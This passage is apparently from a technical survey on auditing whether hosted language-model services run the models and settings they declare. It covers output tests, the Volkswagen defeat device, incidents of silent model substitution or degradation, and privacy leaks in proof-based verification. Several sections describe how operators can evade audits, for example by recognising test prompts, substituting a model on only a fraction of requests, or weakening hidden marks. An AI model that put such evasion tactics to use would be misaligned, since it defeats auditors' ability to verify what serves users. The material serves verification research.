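Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The test's median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test had much less power when the only difference was 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision.

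In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial services from nine providers, all offering versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. A service passed if its answers matched those of the original weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and eleven failed. Perplexity's services failed every test, and the answers from its version of Llama 3 8B were about as different from the original's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

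The test couldn't identify what the eleven services had changed, which could have been the precision, the sampling settings or the model itself. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any change that affects outputs. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. The paper discloses this and says no provider learned of the results before publication.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

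A provider can easily notice someone who sends the same question ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore send each prompt only once and use prompts from real conversations.

For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 answers on its own copy of the declared model. It scores these answers and the service's answer by the average position of their tokens in the model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. The rank of the service's answer is the fraction of the 100 that score lower, such as 0.37 if 37 do. If the service runs the declared model, every rank is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten ranks should fall in each tenth of the range. If a substitute model uses tokens that are unlikely under the declared model, too many ranks will be close to 1.

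Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every share of substituted requests from 0% to 100%. With three small models, the average power was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions but only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions. Because the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, its average power would be about 0.05 even if it couldn't detect substitution at all. The test was much better at detecting hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety training, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

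One of their tests on live services shows how easily comparing text can go wrong. The equality test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it only 21% of the time. The rank test had not flagged it reliably even with the space missing.

### Quantization and part-time substitution

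Cai and colleagues tried several kinds of output tests against operators who want to avoid detection. The tests could usually distinguish different models but often failed to distinguish a model from its quantized version.

One approach trains a classifier to recognise the style of each language model. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who developed these classifiers, reported about 98% accuracy in distinguishing different models and about 80% for models of different sizes in the same series. When Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

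Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. Models often named their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about technical details such as size or precision. An operator can also put "You are LLaMA" in the system prompt. Exam scores hardly change with precision. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard set of questions at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Operators can also easily recognise exam questions. Comparing answers at temperature zero also failed, because none of 100 answers from commercial services exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

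The equality test had a power below 20% for smaller quantized models, and usually close to the 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power of 77.4%, but their median also covers watermarks and 4-bit models. Zhu and colleagues also found the test much weaker against 8-bit models than against 4-bit ones.

The test worked better for larger models, as long as the operator substituted the quantized version for every request. When it handled only 20% of requests, the power fell to about 5%. The formula for $D$ explains why part-time substitution is so effective. If a service uses the substitute for a share $q$ of its requests, the expected difference becomes

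$$D_q = q^2 D_1$$

where $D_1$ is the difference under full substitution. At 20%, only 4% of the signal is left, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers for the same power.

Some services also report the probability of each output token. These probabilities help an auditor more than the text does, but several major providers don't report them, and others can stop doing so. Cai and colleagues consider output tests unreliable against a determined operator and regard trusted hardware as more promising.

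### Asking for random numbers

Language models asked for random numbers favour some over others, as people do. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use these biases to identify the model behind a service. Their system, IRIS, prompts the service for outputs such as eight random digits or 16 random bits. It compares the answers with samples from a trusted service and from models that an operator might substitute, so the auditor doesn't need any model's weights.

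They tested how well IRIS distinguishes a different model from the same model with different settings, using 80 samples each time:

| What the service ran | Share of audits that flagged it |
|---|---|
| Declared model, same settings | 0% |
| Declared model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Declared model, much higher temperature | 30% |
| Declared model, temperature zero | 60% |
| Declared model, different reasoning effort | 61% |
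| Another model | 78% |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. It affects the fingerprint because a model that reasons less repeats its most common numbers more often. At the lowest setting, gpt-oss-120b started its eight digits with 274 in 41% of answers, compared with 8% at a high setting.

IRIS usually doesn't flag small temperature changes, as intended, but a flag is only weak evidence that the operator swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that customers can notice a change in reasoning effort from the number of tokens on their bill. This would help with a service that bills by the token, but the loan applicant never sees a bill.

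The results in the last row come from only three models. In a test with 17 models, IRIS flagged 30% of services that substituted another model on a tenth of requests, 67% of those that did so on a fifth, and 85% of those that did so on three tenths, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models because their fingerprints were too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were closely related models, such as two sizes of Qwen3, and the bank's large and small models could easily be such a pair.

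IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open model. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success, because the providers used different precision or software. But if honest providers differ this much, which of them fail an audit could depend on which service the auditor trusts.

The questions are also easy to spot. A simple text filter flagged all 13 obvious requests for random numbers and three of four disguised ones. Another filter checked the form of the answer, but asking for the bits inside a made-up device log got past it, and the fingerprint still worked. Zhang and colleagues have no solution, however, for an operator who can recognise a request for randomness in any wording. The loan assistant may also not answer such a question if its system prompt limits it to loans.

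### Honest services with different settings

The tests by Zhu and by Gao compare a service with the declared model under one or two standard configurations. Providers choose their own temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. All of these change the answers, so *API-TAIL* tests whether any legitimate configuration of the declared model could have produced them.

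It relies on the fact that a setting such as temperature makes all answers somewhat more or less surprising, whereas part-time substitution produces a few answers that stand out. The surprise of a token is $s = -\ln p$, where $p$ is its probability under the declared model. For an answer with tokens $t = 1, 2, \ldots$, the score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $H_t$ is the average surprise that the model's own choices would have at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance.

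In the earlier example, the tokens "20", "15" and "10" had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Their surprises are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, with an average of 0.90 and a variance of 0.315. "10" is 1.40 more surprising than average, which isn't unusual for one token. But if each of an answer's 25 tokens were drawn with these probabilities, a total surprise more than 8.4 above average would give a score above 3, which the declared model would rarely produce.

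The auditor doesn't know the service's temperature, so it picks the one at which the scores of all the answers add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings. The auditor then counts the answers with a score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, it runs the declared model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and finds the count that each exceeds in at most 5% of honest audits. It uses the highest of these counts, which was between five and eight out of 200 answers.

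The test's developers tried it on 26 honest services for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When the developers left repetition penalties out of the legitimate configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits of short answers.

This table gives the detection rates for 200 requests. Short answers have up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400:

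| Declared model | Substitute | Answers | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Long | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller Qwen3.8-Flash | Long | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside provider | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |
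| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B, a mixture of experts | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B, a mixture of experts | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% |

These are good results for so few requests. After the developers adapted the rank test and the equality test to the same range of honest settings, neither detected any substitution when the substitute wrote 10% of the answers. Still, the threshold limits how small a share the test can find. At 2%, the substitute writes only about four of the 200 answers, too few to reach the threshold even if all four stand out.

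The fifth row shows a serious gap. The substitute was the previous release of the declared model, and even 400 requests didn't help detect it. The same release was much easier to detect when another provider served it, so the way a provider runs a substitute can apparently hide it.

*API-TAIL* would also be of limited use for checking the bank's claim about precision. It treats 8-bit services as honest, and it flagged 4-bit services in at most 1.3% of audits on short answers and between 0% and 53% on long ones.

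System prompts cause the opposite problem, false alarms. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged that service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A regulator without a copy of the loan assistant's system prompt would therefore probably accuse an honest bank. *AgentProv* (2026) raises the same objection to earlier tests. Its own test examines how a model uses tools (outside functions such as a search engine), and it flagged all 630 pairs of different models tested. The test works only when the auditor can see the assistant's tool use.

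### A hidden mark in reasoning summaries

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a system that puts a secret mark in this summary. The operator has to take part in the setup, but after that the auditor only has to read the summaries.

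The auditor chooses a secret list of about 30% of the vocabulary for each model. It then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model use words from its list more often in summaries. Suppose a 100-word summary normally contains about 30 words from the large model's list, and the adapter raises this to 45. If a summary from the bank contains only 31, another model probably wrote it. The auditor sets the threshold by testing real summaries from the declared model.

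Because the mark is deliberate, the auditor can judge a single summary. In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SUMMARK detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, with a false alarm rate of 1%. For the hardest pair of models, it detected 87.4%. It also detected 92% to 99.9% of summaries from 8-bit versions of the three larger models, but only 4% to 45% of those from the smallest model's 8-bit version.

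An operator can still weaken or forge the mark. Translating the summaries into another language and back lowered the average detection rate to 79%. In the most successful forgery, the researchers trained a substitute model on marked summaries, and 63% of its imitations passed as marked.

Even a genuine mark shows only which model wrote the summary. The bank could write its answers with the small model and use the large one for the summaries, which are usually much shorter than the full reasoning. Honest services often use separate models too. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a cheaper, less capable model typically writes the summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that linking the summary to the answer requires further evidence, such as a hardware report.

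### Many requests, one request

Apart from SUMMARK, these tests detect a difference in behaviour across many requests and can't show which component produced a particular answer. If the regulator found that another model had handled about 30% of loan questions, it would have good reason to investigate the bank, but it wouldn't know which model had answered the applicant who asked about 20,000 euros. The seeded token test described earlier can provide evidence about one long answer, but only if the bank shares the seed.

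None of these tests can detect a change that leaves the answers similar. If the bank switched off its filter, for example, the regulator would notice only if its prompts produced drafts that the filter would have blocked. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a provider is running the components it claims to run, especially when the samples are few or the prompts are unrealistic.

### Open and closed models

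What the auditor needs besides the service's answers determines which services it can test:

| Test | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Equality test | Answers from a trusted copy or service |
| IRIS | Answers from a trusted service and from likely substitutes |
| Rank test | The declared model's weights |
| *API-TAIL* | The declared model's weights |
| SUMMARK | The operator's participation during setup |

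The rank test and *API-TAIL* must calculate how likely the declared model was to write each answer, so in practice they work only for open models. For closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, an auditor checking a reseller can use answers from the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the equality test this way on three resellers of closed and open models, and warns that a pass does not certify faithful service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also collects answers from trusted services for the models a reseller might substitute, so it can try to identify the substitute and estimate how often the reseller used it.

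None of this helps check the developer's own service, because a closed model has no independent reference. The auditor can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, a use that Gao and colleagues also suggest. If the regulator saved several hundred of the bank assistant's answers in March, it could test in June whether the assistant had changed. But if the bank was already using the small model in March, the two sets would match. The regulator could avoid this by collecting the March answers while a hardware report confirmed that the large model was running.

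## Deployed systems found running something other than what was declared

Statistical tests have flagged commercial services without showing what those services had changed. In a few other cases, the operator or outside investigators later explained in detail what had run. The best documented of these involves diesel cars, where a correct digest of the software would not have revealed the problem.

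### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen declared that its diesel cars met the legal limits for nitrogen oxides. They did in official tests, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the allowed amount, because the engine software used different settings there. Scientific American reported that the company admitted 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how the software recognised a test. In official tests, a car on rollers follows a published speed profile, so the distance covered after a given time is predictable. The software stored up to seven pairs of curves, each giving the shortest and longest distance that fitted one profile. One pair followed the main US city test, which covers 17.8 kilometres in 31 minutes, to within 4.2 kilometres. A driver on a motorway would leave that range within minutes. Once the car had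 left every range, the software switched to its road settings.

These settings could, for example, change how much exhaust gas went back into the engine. Recirculating more gas reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted 50,000 miles in normal use, but the company had to meet a standard of 120,000 miles.

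The car's software treated nearly every trip as an emissions test until something ruled that out, so a mistake only made the car run cleaner than necessary for a while. A bank could build its request router the same way, sending all questions from a new account to the large model until the customer did something a regulator never would, such as taking out a loan.

Road measurements eventually exposed the difference. Researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars with portable instruments in 2013, and California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen by December 2014. That month, a new software version for the Passat apparently added a check of the steering wheel, which doesn't need to be turned when a car is tested on rollers. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015. The earliest test curves that Contag and colleagues found date from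 May 2007, more than eight years before that accusation.

They also wrote CurveDiff, a program that looks for the same trick in other versions of the software. To compare a trip with a test, the engine software must look up two curves for the same moment and check whether the distance lies between the results. CurveDiff searches for this pattern and compares the curves with published tests. It flagged 406 of 926 versions. In 247 of these, the researchers confirmed that the check influenced the settings for exhaust recirculation. For the other 159, the flag shows that the check was installed, but not that it had any effect.

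### Why an identification number would not have helped

Volkswagen's cars ran the same file in the laboratory and on the road, and it contained the settings for both. A regulator who compared the file's digest with that of the approved version would have found a match.

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates in vehicles and provides for an identification number for the software relevant to a vehicle's approval. Inspectors can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer assigns the number, whereas a digest is computed from the file. A manufacturer that changes the software in a way that affects the approval must seek an extension or a new approval and update the number.

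This can reveal that a car has a software version nobody approved. It would not have exposed Volkswagen's hidden path, which was part of the declared software. The steering-wheel check might have required a new number, but only if Volkswagen had told the authority what the update did.

An unpredictable test would have exposed the cheating sooner. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method that uses vehicle tests to look for suspicious changes in emission controls. The regulator could likewise question the loan assistant from different accounts, with different wording and at different times.

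Reading the software would have helped only an auditor who knew what to look for, because Bosch, which supplied the software, labelled the test detector the "customer-specific acoustic condition". Control-flow attestation could have recorded the software taking different branches on the road and in the laboratory, but engine software also branches differently for legitimate reasons. In one place, the detector's result only selected a row in a table of settings, and selecting a different row need not change the execution path.

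CurveDiff wouldn't detect every such device either. Contag and colleagues found a simpler one by hand in the Fiat 500X, which cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds. A standard test lasts about that long, so the software needed only a timer and didn't have to recognise the test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test or limit emission controls to the laboratory. A bank could do the same by giving every new account the large model for only its first 20 questions.

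### Hosts of Kimi K2

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2, and other companies host the model and sell access to it under that name. In 2025 Moonshot compared several of these hosts with a reference version on tool calling, the model's use of outside tools. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts were only 61–72% similar to the reference on coarse statistics of this behaviour.

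The score doesn't show what those hosts ran instead. In a blog post on the comparison, Chaudhary mentions speculation that some providers use lower precision, and points out that the developer of an open model can't control or observe the software that hosts run. A host could use the right weights and still garble the model's requests for tools. The comparison also can't show how long customers had been getting different results, because it measures each service only at the time of the test.

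Customers could have checked the hosts themselves, without waiting for Moonshot, by rerunning answers at temperature zero with the public weights. A digest of the weights in use would have exposed a host that had quantized the file beforehand, but not one whose software mishandled tool calls.

### Three faults behind one model name

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which the declared models did run, but with faults around them. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three types of chips and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August 2025, three faults overlapped:

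| What happened | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Misconfigured servers sometimes chose absurd tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | 2 September |
| A search for the most probable tokens sometimes lost the best one | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

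The history of the third fault began in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. The following August, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also hidden a bug in the program that translates their code for the chips. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behavior could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

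Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

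Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the audit harder even for the company running the system.

A digest of the weights would have been correct throughout. Comparing the type of server that handled each request with the type the request needed would have been enough to reveal the routing fault. By the earlier sampling formula, checking 373 random requests would have given a 95% chance of finding the fault when it affected 0.8% of requests, and 18 would have been enough when it affected 16%. Anthropic could have made this comparison from the first day without reading any conversations.

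The lost tokens are the kind of error that the seeded token test of Karvonen and colleagues would be suited to detect, and they cite the incident as a reason for their work. The auditor should do the rerun on a different type of chip, because the same type might repeat the mistake. Anthropic's small test program for the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors.

### A worse assistant with the same weights

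Claude Code had a similar problem in spring 2026, in the software between the user and the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints about quality to three changes to that software.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays. It told users in the product and reversed the change on 7 April. A change on 26 March was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again at every later step of the session, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited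 text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

Anthropic says users' reports ultimately led it to these problems. The reasoning bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Engineers tested the system prompt by removing one line at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

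Here too, an auditor would have learned nothing from a digest of the weights, or from a zero-knowledge proof that these weights had produced the answer from the input they received, because the input itself was wrong. A log with a digest of the system prompt would have shown the change on 16 April, and a record of the complete input would have shown that reasoning was missing. To find out that answers had become worse, somebody would still have had to test the product that customers used.

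### Requests that OpenAI sent to another model

In 2025, paying ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-5 noticed that some conversations switched to a more restrictive model without warning. The Czech report *OpenAI čelí kritice* (cdr.cz) describes complaints on Reddit and other forums that users couldn't turn the switching off. Nick Turley of OpenAI replied that the system switched models temporarily, for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics". OpenAI had earlier said it wanted ChatGPT to respond better to signs of distress.

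OpenAI may well have had a good reason, but users still received a different component from the one they selected. The complaints appeared over days or weeks and don't establish when the first switch happened. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by showing the responding model's name next to each answer. A signed receipt would also have given users lasting evidence of what OpenAI said it had run.

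Logging helped a programmer detect a model mismatch in February 2026. The programmer had selected GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's model for writing software, and noticed that it had become slower and felt different in the afternoon. In less than a day, the programmer turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 in the field for the model's name. The programmer posted the log entry in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News.

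According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers check for suspicious hacking-related activity and reroute high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in this area. OpenAI acknowledges that they may also flag legitimate work. At first, only the newest test version of its command-line program notified users when their traffic was rerouted, and OpenAI planned to add notices elsewhere within days.

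A simple log was enough because OpenAI's software recorded the substitution truthfully. If the entry had been false, the user's only evidence would have been the change in speed and style.

Operators can also avoid a false declaration by promising less. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA* reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT replaced its list of model names with three modes, Instant, Thinking and Pro. ChatGPT now selects the underlying model automatically more often, although users can still find older models and turn off automatic switching in the settings. If the bank promised only a "thorough mode" for loan questions, the regulator could no longer accuse it of using the wrong model.

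### A hidden safeguard in Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that some users would get altered answers without being told. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduces two products with the same weights, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Fable 5 has additional safeguards, for example against hacking, but a digest of the weights would be identical for both.

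*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the document's original text, which described a further safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would not see that the safeguard had been applied. Anthropic said it might edit the prompt, add numbers to the activations to steer them, or use a small set of extra weights. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

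Critics almost immediately found the passage on page 13 of the 319-page document. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company backed down late the next evening, on 10 June, and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic apologised and explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

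This is a real advantage, but it made auditing harder. The document disclosed the rule but not which answers it affected. A researcher who got a poor answer about chip design could not have known whether the model was bad at the subject or Anthropic had weakened it. Academic tests of the model could have measured the safeguard by mistake.

Outsiders would have struggled to find the alteration without the disclosure. None of the three methods requires changing the main weights file. At 0.03% of traffic, the sampling formula calls for about 10,000 random checks, even if each one could reveal the alteration. Questions about random numbers or Wikipedia passages would probably never trigger it. A truthful log of every prompt edit and extra component would have shown it directly. A hardware report would have too, if it covered the serving software and an auditor could read the code.

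### How often this happens

These cases prove that deliberate substitution and accidental faults both occur in deployed systems. They can't show how common either is, because undetected cases go unreported. Counting published incidents would also make operators that disclose more of their faults look worse. For example, much of what outsiders know about the faults in Claude comes from Anthropic's own accounts.

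Complaints are also a biased way of finding cases. Programmers who use the same model all day notice when it starts losing earlier context or slows down. An applicant who asks the loan assistant one question has nothing to compare the answer with, and would hardly notice a change from 16-bit to 8-bit precision.

Estimating how often services run something other than what they declared requires a planned sample that includes services nobody suspects. The surveys of commercial AI services do this on a small scale, and governments did it for cars after the Volkswagen scandal. According to the University of Michigan, Britain, Germany and France tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit they had met in the laboratory. The carmakers argued that their devices fell under legal exemptions, for example for engines under heavy load, so the tests did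 not show how many carmakers had broken the law.

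## How much each kind of evidence reveals about the internals

In several of these cases, a truthful record of the prompts, software and settings would have exposed the problem. Operators rarely want to hand over such a record because it contains trade secrets and customers' data. Some evidence lets auditors check the system without seeing this information, but other evidence that looks harmless reveals more than the operator intends.

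### Guessing what a digest stands for

The bank's log contains a digest of the system prompt. Nobody can work backwards from the digest to the prompt, but anyone who sees the log can test a guess by hashing it and comparing the result. Suppose a competitor has a leaked copy of an old version and expects only two numbers to have changed: the largest loan the assistant may mention and the lowest income it accepts. With 100 plausible values for each, there are 10,000 candidate prompts. A laptop that hashes a million prompts a second could test them all in a hundredth of a second. A version name such as "large-2026-03-14" is even easier to find, since ten possible names and a year of dates give 3,650 candidates.

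The bank can prevent this by logging a commitment instead, which includes a secret random number called a salt. With a 256-bit salt, the competitor has to guess the prompt and the salt together, from $10{,}000 \times 2^{256}$, or about $10^{81}$, combinations. The salt has to be long, because a 16-bit salt has only 65,536 possible values, and the same laptop would try all 655 million combinations in 11 minutes. The salt also has to stay secret. If the bank printed it next to the digest, the competitor could include it in each of the 10,000 guesses.

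If the bank uses one salt for each version of the prompt, the regulator can see from the log when the prompt changed but can't read the prompt. If the bank uses a new salt for every entry, the regulator can't see the changes either, and would need the bank to open entries or prove that they all contain the same prompt.

Guessing works when the hidden data is predictable. Song found that in the design of FlashProve-Next, the record of an empty answer contains only fixed padding. Its digest would always be the same, so Song adds a fresh 256-bit salt. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, has the same problem with quantized weights. Each weight can take only a few values, so an auditor who suspects what a row contains could compute its commitment and compare. The system therefore adds a random number to each row's commitment.

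If the bank downloaded its model, a competitor could try to identify it by hashing every popular open model, along with its common 8-bit versions, and looking for the bank's digest. This wouldn't work for a secret model, because nobody could guess all its weights.

### Proofs that use up a commitment

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates how many of them would reveal a closed model.

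The leak comes from how Sable stores the weights before committing to them. If a model has only two weights, 3 and 2, the operator treats them as the line $3+2x$ and commits to its values at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$, which are 5, 7, 9 and 11. Each proof reveals one of these values, chosen at random, for the auditor to check against the commitment. A single value fits many lines, but an auditor who has seen 5 at $x=1$ and 9 at $x=3$ can work out that the line is $3+2x$ and read off both weights.

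Sable does this with columns of about 8.4 million weights, each stored as twice as many values. Any half of the values determines the whole column. Each proof opens 153 random groups of four values, out of $2^{22}$ groups, so after $T$ proofs an outsider has seen an expected fraction of

$$1-e^{-153T/2^{22}}$$

This reaches one half at $T = 2^{22}\ln 2/153 \approx 19{,}000$. A regulator who asked for 299 proofs a month, as in the earlier sampling example, would need more than five years to collect that many. But if the bank attached a proof to each of a million answers a month, applicants who pooled their proofs could recover the model in 14 hours.

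FlashProve hides the weights with random numbers, but these also run out. According to Solberg, one commitment covers at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, consistent with the roughly 16 million reported by Help Net Security. The operator then has to make a new commitment. A company that proved every answer might do this often, but the bank's 299 proofs a month would not use up one commitment in a century, even with only one proof per batch.

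A replacement commitment contains different random numbers, so it looks different from the old one even if the weights are the same. The regulator would need a proof that both commitments contain the same model, or would have to repeat the March tests.

Song avoids the limit by checking the opened values inside the proof, where no outsider sees them. This requires the bank to store up to 64 bytes per parameter, or about 4.5 terabytes for its large model. The one-time proof that the commitment is well formed took an hour on a consumer GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

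Proofs can also reveal one customer's data to another. Anyone checking a Sable proof that covers several requests needs the questions and answers from all of them. The bank could send such a proof to a regulator entitled to see that data, but not to the applicants.

### What a proof may still give away

Even a proof that hides the weights perfectly usually comes with a public description of the model. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), this description normally includes the arrangement and width of the layers, the number of attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to each other), and how the model encodes word order and rescales its activations. A competitor would learn much about the bank's design from this. Song wants to hide the number of layers and whether the model is a mixture of experts, but the current version still reveals the model's rough shape.

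Timing can also leak information. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could reveal something about the weights, a risk the prototype doesn't address. An operator that proves only a sample could deliver all the month's proofs at a fixed hour, so the regulator never sees how long each one took. Song is stricter and requires that nothing secret affect a proof's size, when it arrives or whether it fails. FlashProve-Next therefore always performs the same number of checks, even when a short answer needs fewer.

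Failed proofs are the least obvious leak. Some honest floating-point answers have no valid proof under an integer model, and whether this happens depends on the hidden activations. Suppose a competitor believes the bank uses one of two models, and has found a question for which the proof fails 1% of the time with the first model and never with the second. By the sampling formula, if the bank uses the first model, asking the question 299 times gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Song shows that any failure rate above zero lets an outsider distinguish models this way, given enough requests.

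The rounding limits in FlashProve-Next make such failures rare, with a goal of at most one in about a million answers, even for questions designed to cause one. These limits are also less strict than exact agreement, so the operator trades some certainty about the model for more secrecy.

### Reruns and random paths

Recomputation reveals the most about the internals. Song points out that an auditor who reruns an answer needs the weights, the complete text including hidden prompts, and the random seed. A customer of a closed model never has these. A regulator could demand them, but would then have to protect a copy of the bank's model and its applicants' financial data.

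The random-path test of Anchuri and colleagues doesn't require a copy of the model, but each activation on the path exposes its inputs and the weights that connect them to it. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 activations, each path exposes 4,096 of about 17 million weights.

The roughly 12,300 paths that give a 95% chance of catching a forger who changes a single activation also open, on average, 95% of the layer's activations and reveal 95% of its incoming weights. The percentages are equal because a false activation can be found only by opening it, and opening an activation reveals its incoming weights. A bank that wanted this level of assurance for a layer would therefore have to disclose nearly all of that layer.

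Checking one path per request may be enough to detect ordinary substitution, which changes most activations. A monthly sample of 299 requests would then reveal about 7% of the layer's weights after one month and 58% after a year, unless the bank retrained the model during that time. The opened activations may also contain information about the applicants' questions.

### Sealed evaluation environments

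The regulator could avoid all this if a machine it trusts did the rerun and reported only the result. The hardware-protected audits described earlier work this way, but they require trust in the chip's manufacturer. Rival governments would probably not accept that, since each would suspect the other of tampering with the chips.

In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a design for this harder case. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that the operator wants to break an agreement in secret and that the auditor wants to steal the operator's models. Applied to a single request, the design works like this:

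1. The request reaches a group of servers through a network cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on the cable copies all the traffic and hashes it in groups of packets, without interpreting it.
2. The tap sends only the digests out of the building. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator and the auditor identical copies, which both store.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself and recomputes the digests, to confirm that the tap sends nothing else. It also writes a list of which digests belong to which requests.
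4. Later, the auditor picks digests at random and sends its choice into a sealed environment in the operator's building through a one-way link.
5. The operator supplies the matching traffic, together with the weights, software versions, batch sizes and other details needed to repeat the computation.
6. At least three small computer clusters check the traffic against the digests and rerun the model. The operator trusts one cluster, the auditor another and a third party the third. They also apply the agreed rules, for example that the model is on an approved list.
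7. The environment releases a result only if the clusters agree. If they find no problem, the result can be just a list of the digests they checked.

If the operator can't supply matching traffic, it fails the audit. If the rerun gives a different answer, the parties have to investigate whether the cause is a false claim or a technical fault. Cankaya wants them to agree beforehand on how to investigate, because a cheating operator could otherwise blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

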